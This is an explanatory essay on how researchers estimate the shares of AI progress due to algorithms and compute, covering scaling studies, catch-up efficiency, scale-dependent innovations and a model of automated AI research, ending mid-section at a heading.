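Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much improvement the growth in compute would have produced by itself and treat the rest as algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists measure productivity. Economists subtract the contribution of extra workers and machines from the growth in output and call the remainder the Solow residual.

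Suppose a 2023 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50 on a capability scale, and a 2025 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 75. Suppose also that, in a family of models that differ only in size, ten times the compute adds 10 points. Compute then explains 10 points of the 25-point gain, or 40%, and better methods explain the other 15. To gain those 15 points from compute alone, the developer of the 2023 model would have needed 10^(15/10), or about 32, times as much compute. This factor is called the compute-equivalent gain, and over two years it works out to about 5.6-fold a year.

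The answer depends heavily on how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

| Points per tenfold rise in compute | Points from compute | Points left over | Compute-equivalent gain per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 100-fold | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 5.6-fold | 40% |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 2.2-fold | 60% |

The two models are the same in every row. A researcher who underestimates the value of compute by half will conclude that methods improve 100-fold a year instead of 5.6-fold.

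### Older fields

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was an early comparison of gains from algorithms and hardware, in areas including chess and Go, factoring large numbers, simulating physics and machine learning. The data were noisy, but in many of these areas algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, so hardware supplied between half and two-thirds of the total gains there.

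In some fields, researchers can separate the effects of algorithms and hardware much more cleanly by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 experiment of this kind with programs that solve logic problems. Programs from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware, so algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally to progress over those two decades.

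They also cite a comparison of programs for planning problems, such as scheduling, over roughly the same two decades. Hardware made the programs 20 times as fast. Better methods made them another 9 times as fast on one class of problems and another 50 times as fast on a harder class. Measured on a logarithmic scale, hardware therefore accounted for 58% of the total speedup on the first class and 43% on the second. A survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that progress varied far more. On problems of moderate size, 30–43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others had barely improved.

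For image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction each year. Ho and colleagues report that in this study algorithms accounted for 25–70% of the gains, compute for 30–55% and larger datasets for 10–30%. The halving time is also uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives its 95% interval as 4 to 25 months.

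### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues then applied the same approach to 231 language models tested on predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles or newspaper text. They started from the 2022 scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its parameters and training data, and added the publication date. In their version, each year has the same effect on loss as multiplying the parameters by one constant factor and the data by another. Larger factors mean that methods improved faster.

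"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which later writers usually round to three. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that methods became 22,000 times as efficient. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

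Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose old methods with little compute score 20. More compute alone raises the score to 50, better methods alone raise it to 30, and both together raise it to 80. Compute adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, for an average of 40. Methods add 10 points if they come first and 30 if they come second, for an average of 20, so compute gets two-thirds of the credit.

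By this measure, scaling up models and data accounted for 60–95% of the improvement. The share depends heavily on the starting point. Scaling accounts for 81% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, and 93% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The second share is higher because both models already used the transformer, the most important invention of the period and the network design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain was about 7, with an interval of 3 to 46.

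No model in the data directly shows a saving close to 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that their result is not a reason to think modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one.

A more basic problem is that developers choose how much compute to use, and their choice may depend on how good their methods are (Whitfill, 2025, *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*). If the developers with the best methods in a given year also use the most compute, the fitted formula attributes part of their advantage to compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. If developers with poor methods use extra compute to compensate, the estimate comes out too high. Whitfill's summary of the note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, reports a simulation in which the error reached a factor of four in either direction.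 He also found weak evidence that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress in language models was nine times too high, which would mean that methods improve by only about 13% a year.

### Newer estimates

The 2024 study covers only pre-training and ends in 2023. Ho and colleagues' benchmark study, which put GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on one scale, includes later models. They avoided part of Whitfill's problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share the same methods and data. They had enough information on three families, all from Meta. On average, ten times the compute raised a model's capability by 0.39 units. They used this figure to remove the effect of compute from the leading models' gains, and found that better methods had added 0.30 units a year.

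This means the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so methods account for a little over half of the progress and compute for the rest.

However, the three families give very different results. The slope from Llama 2 implies that methods improved fourfold a year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Including statistical error, the range is from no improvement to 50-fold. Methods could have supplied anything from a fifth to nine-tenths of the yearly gain in capability. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to drop it.

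Comparing individual models gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the fitted formula. Epoch AI points out that gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores substantially higher on the MMLU exam questions. The difference implies that methods improved by a factor of two to five a year.

Another comparison suggests slower progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post that questions claims of rapid exponential gains, considers nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at a 600th of the training cost. If chips improved by 49% a year over the seven years between the two, they account for a factor of 16 and better methods for the remaining factor of about 37, or only 1.7-fold a year. The result may be weak evidence about progress at the frontier, though, since few people have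 spent the past seven years trying to build a better GPT-2.

Epoch AI's 2026 review of the evidence found error bars on the rate of algorithmic progress that ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and was lead author of both studies, has moved away from his earlier figure of threefold. His best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He adds that this guess might change from day to day.

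### Catching up is faster than leading

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had produced each level of capability. If one model scores 30 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later another does so with 10²⁴, the requirement has fallen tenfold. He repeated this for a range of scores, using models released between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using his subjective weights was about 60-fold.

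Scher calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and often knows roughly how the leader got there. It can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of that model's training compute. The leader has no better model to imitate. The compute needed to match last year's capability can therefore fall 60-fold while the best model improves much more slowly.

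The individual results vary widely. For one score the compute requirement fell twofold a year, and for another about 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark study, argued in a discussion below the post that such results showed the method was unreliable. He suspected that the high figures came from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models known for using a lot of compute inefficiently. When Scher removed both, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress. He still expected the method to overestimate it, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

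*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of threefold to 60-fold a year from this literature. The upper figure is useful there because a government that limits training compute needs to know how soon a small project could match today's large ones. It would be a mistake to use it to predict how fast the frontier will advance.

### Do the leading companies have a secret?

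Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separate two kinds of algorithmic progress. Some methods spread through the whole field, while others stay within one company. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They converted each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitted

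log-odds = effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Being released in the last of the three periods instead of the first adds 0.69. The shared compute-equivalent gain is therefore 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

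Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher in log-odds. Their formula predicts a gain of 2.9 from extra compute, 0.7 from shared progress and 0.3 from the change of developer. These add up to 3.9, more than the actual gain, because Llama 2 scored about 0.9 higher than the formula predicts and GPT-4.5 about 0.5 lower.

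There are good reasons to doubt that share. The calculation uses 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5's training compute, eight times Epoch AI's figure for the largest known training run. OpenAI hasn't published the number, and for models with unpublished compute, Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimates, which they say are very uncertain. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.2. But when they repeated the analysis without the models whose figures came from that website, compute was still the largest factor.

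Starting from Llama 2 also overstates the growth in frontier compute, making it appear to rise 5,000-fold in under two years. GPT-4 had come out four months before Llama 2, was already much stronger, and had used far more training compute.

Their own results for large models also give compute a smaller role. When they fitted the formula to the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47, and the same calculation gives a shared gain of 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. With that slope, even the full 5,000-fold increase in compute explains only about two-thirds of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. A sample of 61 models is too small to settle the question, but this result makes the 80–90% figure less certain.

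Methods matter more behind the frontier than at it. Between the first and last models that Mertens and colleagues compare, the compute needed for a low score of about 15% fell 50-fold among major developers. Shared progress and company secrets contributed about equally to this fall. When they included small developers, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold.

Part of that saving depends on compute that the calculation leaves out. The later, more efficient model in the comparison is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, listed at 10²¹·⁴ FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what remained to imitate the original. The figure covers only the imitation training. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than five times the compute of the older model in the comparison.

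How much a company gains from its own secret methods is hard to measure. The highest estimates are for Nvidia and Microsoft, whose models are estimated to get about 60 times as much out of their compute as those of small developers. Many of Microsoft's models belong to its Phi series, which was trained largely on text written by bigger models. OpenAI's estimated advantage is about tenfold, but the estimate is so uncertain that it may have no advantage at all. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for compute and release date, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

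The study leaves out reasoning models because nobody outside the companies that build them knows how much compute these models use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them to the analysis, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

### Developers with less compute

Developers with less compute have sometimes stayed close to the leaders, which suggests that progress doesn't come almost entirely from compute. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and reportedly with less training compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models overall. It later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the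 gap ranging from four to 14 months.

These lags look too short for compute to be decisive. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and matches its results seven months later. The follower's methods must then have become ten times as efficient in seven months, a rate of about 52-fold a year. If efficiency improved threefold a year, catching up would take just over two years.

A rate of 52-fold is close to MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress and well above most estimates for the frontier, again probably because followers can copy leaders. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek's speed is easier to explain if methods improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. In Mertens and colleagues' results, DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, a smaller advantage than any other major developer had. This doesn't support the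 popular idea that DeepSeek made up for scarce chips with unusually clever methods, although the study excludes the reasoning models that made it famous.

Short lags between leaders and followers show that a capability soon becomes reachable with much less compute, but not that the follower could have reached it first. To show that, researchers would need an example of a developer reaching the frontier with little compute and no access to the leaders' work, and no such developer has come near it. Chinese models have stayed behind American ones since 2023, which fits the view that compute decides who leads, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

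### Time saved at work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured progress by how much time AI saves people. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave them professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of 13 models chosen at random. People finished about 8% faster for each year later that their model was released.

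Merali divided this gain between compute and algorithms by fitting a second line to the models' training compute. Ten times the compute cut the time by about 6%. Compute was growing roughly sixfold a year, so it accounted for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points of yearly improvement, leaving 3.5 for algorithms. The paper's summary gives the split as 56% to 44%, but these figures work out to 58% and 42%.

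The experiment can't support a figure that exact. The effect of compute has a p-value of 0.31, so chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about three times in ten. A rough 95% interval for compute's share, calculated from that p-value, runs from below zero to above 100%. The estimate is also biased in compute's favour because the second line doesn't account for release dates. Models with more compute tend to be newer, so the 4.8 points include some of the benefit of better methods.

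People also failed to use everything the models could do. On the analytical tasks, the strongest models earned grades above 6 out of 7 when working alone, but people who used them averaged about 4.3, no better than people who used weak models. Time saved is a more practical measure than a benchmark score, but it depends on the user as well as the model.

### Why the percentages disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears if every estimate is compared with the same growth in compute. The table uses the growth in compute for frontier training runs, which is fivefold per year.

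| Estimate | Yearly gain from methods | Compute's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images, 2022 | 2.5-fold | 64% |
| Ho and colleagues, word prediction, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 62% |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods only, 2026 | 3.5-fold | 56% |
| Ho and colleagues, many benchmarks, 2025 | 6-fold | 47% |
| Epoch AI's guess, including post-training, 2026 | 10-fold | 41% |

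Compute's estimated shares are now much closer together than 41% and 90%. They still fall as the estimates include more kinds of improvement, since the first two rows leave out everything developers do to a language model after pre-training. Compute's share would be 70% at the low end of Ho's error bars (twofold) and 29% at the high end (50-fold).

Compute also grows as methods improve. If every new model has both more compute and better methods than the last, many different ways of dividing the credit between them fit the record equally well. Researchers can find out which division is right by training old designs at new sizes, but this is expensive at the frontier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also supports Epoch AI's warning that a method's gain can depend on scale, in which case no single division would be correct.

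Perhaps the largest omission in these studies is data quality. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the gain. Developers now filter their text carefully, buy material from specialist firms such as Surge AI, which had revenue of over $1 billion, and use existing models to generate more text.

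None of the studies can separate the effect of better training data from that of better algorithms, so both are counted in the remainder, the progress that added compute doesn't explain. Paying experts to write examples takes human work, but it doesn't require a new idea about intelligence. Text written by a large model is partly a product of that model's training compute, as with Minitron, so some of the remainder should be credited to compute. A large remainder therefore doesn't prove that progress depended on scientific insight.

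Even a correct split wouldn't show how much slower progress would have been with worse computers. In a 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if computing had become only five times cheaper instead of about 20 times, roughly half the improvement on a logarithmic scale. It also asked what would have happened with half as much progress in algorithms, or with half as much effort put into data. Researchers expected a substantial loss in each case.

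If hardware supplied 60% of progress, halving its improvement would have reduced progress by 30% if everything else had stayed the same. But with slower computers, researchers would probably also have run fewer experiments and found fewer good methods, making the loss larger. They might also have worked harder on efficiency, or their employers might have bought more machines, making the loss smaller. Survey respondents could account for these effects only by guessing.

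## Do better algorithms themselves depend on more computing power?

Estimates of how much AI progress comes from algorithms and how much from compute usually assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. In an appendix to their benchmark study, Ho and colleagues considered the alternative, that new methods make capability rise more steeply with compute, but they lacked the data to test it. If the most important innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage grows with the amount of compute, some of what looks like software progress is due to growth in compute.

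In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for such inventions. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of 2012–2023 to find out which could have produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 study of language models had estimated for those years.

### Removing one invention at a time

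The researchers started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and replaced one part at a time with an older version. They measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them could reach.

No single part had a large effect. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's calculation instead of after it. The modern optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight adjustments, gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44. The schedule for shrinking the step size during training made less than a 5% difference.

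The gains also overlapped. Reverting four parts together made training only 1.33 times less efficient, compared with the 3.55 times expected from multiplying the separate results. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old part works worse in a modern network than it did alongside other old parts. If so, anyone who multiplies the improvements claimed in separate papers will overestimate the total.

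The measured gain at this scale was 7.9-fold, including the switch from the previous design to the transformer. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and one more design change raised the total to about 76-fold, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Two designs that scale differently

The earlier design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed number of values, which it updates after every token. If a detective story names the gardener's brother on page one, the summary has to retain that name through thousands of updates for the LSTM to use it on page ten. A transformer can directly access every earlier token within its context window and draw on the ones that seem relevant, including the name.

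Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of how unpredictable the text is, and fitted a power law to what remained. For the LSTM and a transformer built with older parts, the fits were

LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: excess loss = 74.9 / C^0.089

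where C is training compute in FLOP. The transformer's larger exponent means that its excess loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer:

LSTM's compute / transformer's compute ≈ 0.000077 × C^0.328

where C is now the transformer's compute.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | LSTM's compute for the same loss | Ratio |
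|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 3 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

The transformer's advantage becomes about ten times as large with every thousandfold increase in compute, even though the design is the same in every row. If the two exponents had been equal, the advantage would have stayed constant. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly equal exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, when they compared older and newer transformers.

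The size of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. An LSTM needs 1,300 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, but an LSTM trained with 10²² FLOP uses only about 220 times as much compute as a transformer that matches it. The published totals seem to use the first comparison, which gives the larger number.

### An error that grew with the models

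The other scale-dependent change corrected Jared Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training text. By their formulas, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP should use 1.4 billion parameters and 12 billion tokens, or about eight tokens per parameter. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP should use 1.2 trillion parameters and only 140 billion tokens, or fewer than one token for every eight parameters. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter.

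The 2020 advice came from experiments with small models and was close to right for them. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that correcting it barely reduces the compute needed between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, but reduces it 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP. This gain required no new network design, but it is substantial only with a large computing budget.

The calculation behind these savings assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, but for many models, nobody outside the company knows whether they did. It also uses the original constants of the 2022 scaling law. With the corrected constants, the 3.7-fold saving shrinks to about 2.4-fold. This would mostly attribute less of the savings to the rebalancing and more to the transformer, because the estimate for the two together comes from the fitted curves.

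### How much of the gain is really compute?

Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

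The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the extrapolated gain. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gives 91% for the paper's first version, but that figure is for 2 × 10²³ FLOP, where these changes account for more of the gain. The new total is still 6.5 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold estimate.

The 88% overstates the share of measured software progress that depended on growth in compute, because the transformer would have been an improvement even if nobody had bought a bigger computer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations together gave about a 20-fold gain for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the remaining factor of about 170 appears only as runs get larger. That factor is 63% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is a better estimate of that share. The percentage would be different if the starting run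 were larger or smaller.

This makes algorithmic progress hard to measure. Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the transformer and had only trained it with 4.1 times as much compute each year, which is the trend for notable models. Their methods would have seemed to improve by about 60% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against the first transformer. Steady gains over an old method are therefore not evidence that researchers are still inventing better ones.

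For the hardware-driven model, this raises compute's share of past progress above the usual estimates. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats a larger exponent as equivalent to multiplying a growth rate by a constant. With the exponents above, a transformer whose compute grows fivefold a year improves as fast as an LSTM whose compute grows 8.5-fold. The usual method would attribute the extra factor of 1.7 to better algorithms.

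This dependence also makes forecasts more sensitive to a slowdown in compute growth. The crossing calculation treated algorithmic progress as a separate factor that would continue if compute stopped growing. Using the first version's figures, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from the one-time switch to the transformer.

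### Recognizing a good idea

More compute may also make good ideas easier to notice. A researcher comparing a new method with a well-tuned old one can miss an advantage of a few per cent, but is unlikely to miss a hundredfold advantage. Forethought suggests that if nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM by then. Some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, so a laboratory with small computers would reject them.

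The opposite error happens too. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A lab with little compute would need unusually good judgement to avoid both errors, while one with more compute can run the larger test. This is some of the best support for the trade-off claim.

### How far the results can be trusted

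Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, a 2017 model. Epoch AI objected that the first version of their paper extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, and was reluctant to rely heavily on one paper. A method might be scale-dependent at some scales and not at others.

The total gain is very sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents is 25% larger or smaller, a change of about 0.006 in one exponent, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Even that range assumes that the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across the range, so the paper's qualitative conclusion is much more reliable than its estimate of a 3,360-fold gain.

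The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the transformer's. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer LSTM because it beat a two-layer version at the sizes they tested, but a vastly larger one might need a different design. Their text samples were also only 128 tokens long, too short to test how well an LSTM retains information from much earlier in a text. Longer samples could have increased the transformer's advantage.

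Data is a bigger omission, since Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models that combined designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs cut it 3.7-fold.

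Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they found that later changes to the model brought modest gains at small scale. They warn that their runs may be too small to show the full benefit of some methods, including several meant mainly to keep very large runs from failing.

They also suspect that better data matters less for large models. A small network has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites another paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, the gains from some software progress shrink as compute grows, the reverse of what happened with the transformer.

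Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated the effect of scale. Most of the 2.6-fold gain they group under "everything else" comes from mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each token. For this design, they used a constant twofold gain from earlier studies. Forethought cites two papers that found the gain grows with compute, though they disagree about its size. One estimates 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* says the full benefit appears only when each design gets its own best ratio of training text to active parameters.

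The study also doesn't cover post-training, for which there is no comparable curve. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale to some extent, because a model has to succeed occasionally before a program can reward it. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, the chance is 0.06%, so training has almost no successes to reward. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. But it also observes that capabilities improved in the year before its February 2026 review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

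Mertens and colleagues found the largest savings in compute among modest models. This need not contradict the MIT result, because their efficient small models had thousands of times the training compute of those in the MIT experiments, and some had learned from larger models. Small developers can therefore gain a great deal from algorithmic progress in the broad sense, even if they gain little from changing the network design.

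### Did methods follow the budgets?

Suppose the MIT result is right about the past. It still doesn't follow that progress would stop if compute did, according to an appendix in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. The appendix compares two formulas for capability C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

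C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

The first is the standard assumption. The second is a deliberately extreme version of scale dependence, in which algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. With compute fixed at T = 100 in arbitrary units, the two give these results.

| Quality of algorithms, A | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
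| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Under the first formula, capability rises as long as researchers improve the algorithms. Under the second, capability stops rising at T², and better algorithms add nothing more until compute increases. If the algorithms are already better than the hardware can make full use of, doubling compute quadruples capability. An economist who measured the algorithms by dividing capability by compute (C/T) would then report that they had become twice as good, though they had not changed.

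Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues' work conclusively rules out the first formula, though "conclusively" is too strong for a result that relies on such a long extrapolation. But they doubt that the second formula describes a law of nature. Developers may have found methods that work at large scale because they were scaling up. If compute had been scarce, they would have had no reason to look for such methods and no way to test them. Researchers with permanently limited compute might instead find methods that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

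GPT-2 offers some support for this. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold fall, between 2019 and 2026, in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. Making the same allowance for faster chips as in the nanochat comparison would leave about a 44-fold fall. That is much larger than the gain from redesigning small transformers in either experiment, and people achieved it while working on a fixed and fairly small target, though better data probably helped. This suggests that deliberate work on small runs can make training much more efficient, but not that such work could replace the next hundredfold increase in computing power at the frontier.

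### The hardware lottery

The type of computer also affects which ideas people pursue. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example was neural networks. Researchers had the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran them badly, and the field took off only after people adapted graphics chips to the job. Hooker points out that Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

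The transformer may also have succeeded partly because it suited the chips developers happened to have. During training, an LSTM has to work through a text in order, because each update needs the result of the one before. A transformer can process all the tokens at once, which suits a chip that does thousands of calculations in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues counted FLOP, which leaves out this advantage, so the transformer's lead in practice was probably even larger than their figures show.

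Hooker's argument is difficult to test because ideas that run poorly on existing hardware rarely get a large trial. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for computer vision, need operations that standard AI chips perform slowly, but this doesn't show whether they weren't widely adopted because of the chips or because they weren't good enough. If AGI requires a method that today's chips run poorly, buying more of those chips will do little to make it easier to build. As the chips get better at running transformers, it will also become harder to justify trying a rival method.

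## Once AI can improve its own software, does it still need more hardware?

People have done nearly all of the research behind past improvements in AI methods. Under the transcension argument, AI would take over that research, and progress would sustain itself even on existing computers. Many researchers now call the extreme case, in which AI makes years of progress in months or less, an intelligence explosion. Whether this could happen without new hardware depends on how much research a better AI can do and how much of that research needs large experiments.

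### The feedback condition

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine that AI has automated all AI software research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. But the next improvement is harder to find, because researchers have already found the easier ones.

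If hardware is fixed, the pace of software progress depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research so far. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes

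2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. Suppose a company starts with 100 automated researchers and the first doubling takes 100 researcher-months of work.

| Round | Researchers | Researcher-months needed, r = 1.2 | Time, r = 1.2 | Researcher-months needed, r = 0.7 | Time, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 month | 100 | 1 month |
| 2 | 200 | 178 | 0.89 months | 269 | 1.35 months |
| 3 | 400 | 317 | 0.79 months | 725 | 1.81 months |

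After three rounds, software is eight times as efficient in both cases, which takes 2.7 months if r is 1.2 and 4.2 months if it is 0.7. The tenth doubling takes about 11 days in the first case and more than 14 months in the second. At 1.2, even an infinite number of rounds would take only about nine months, so the model has to fail before then.

Progress could still be fast for a while with r below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this may roughly match today's growth in AI capacity from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

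This condition is a version of Yudkowsky's 1998 Transcend Point that researchers can try to measure. He required each gain in intelligence to lead to another at least as large, or nearly so. Similarly, at r = 1, each doubling of efficiency leads to another in the same time. However, he thought the point almost certainly required a minimum amount of computing power, while the amount of hardware cancels out of the modern condition. A company with ten times as many chips would start with 1,000 researchers and finish the first round in three days, but its second round would still take 0.89 or 1.35 times as long as its first. In this model, more hardware makes every round faster but doesn't change whether the rounds get shorter. A minimum could still apply earlier, in building an AI that can do the research at all.

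### Is r above 1?

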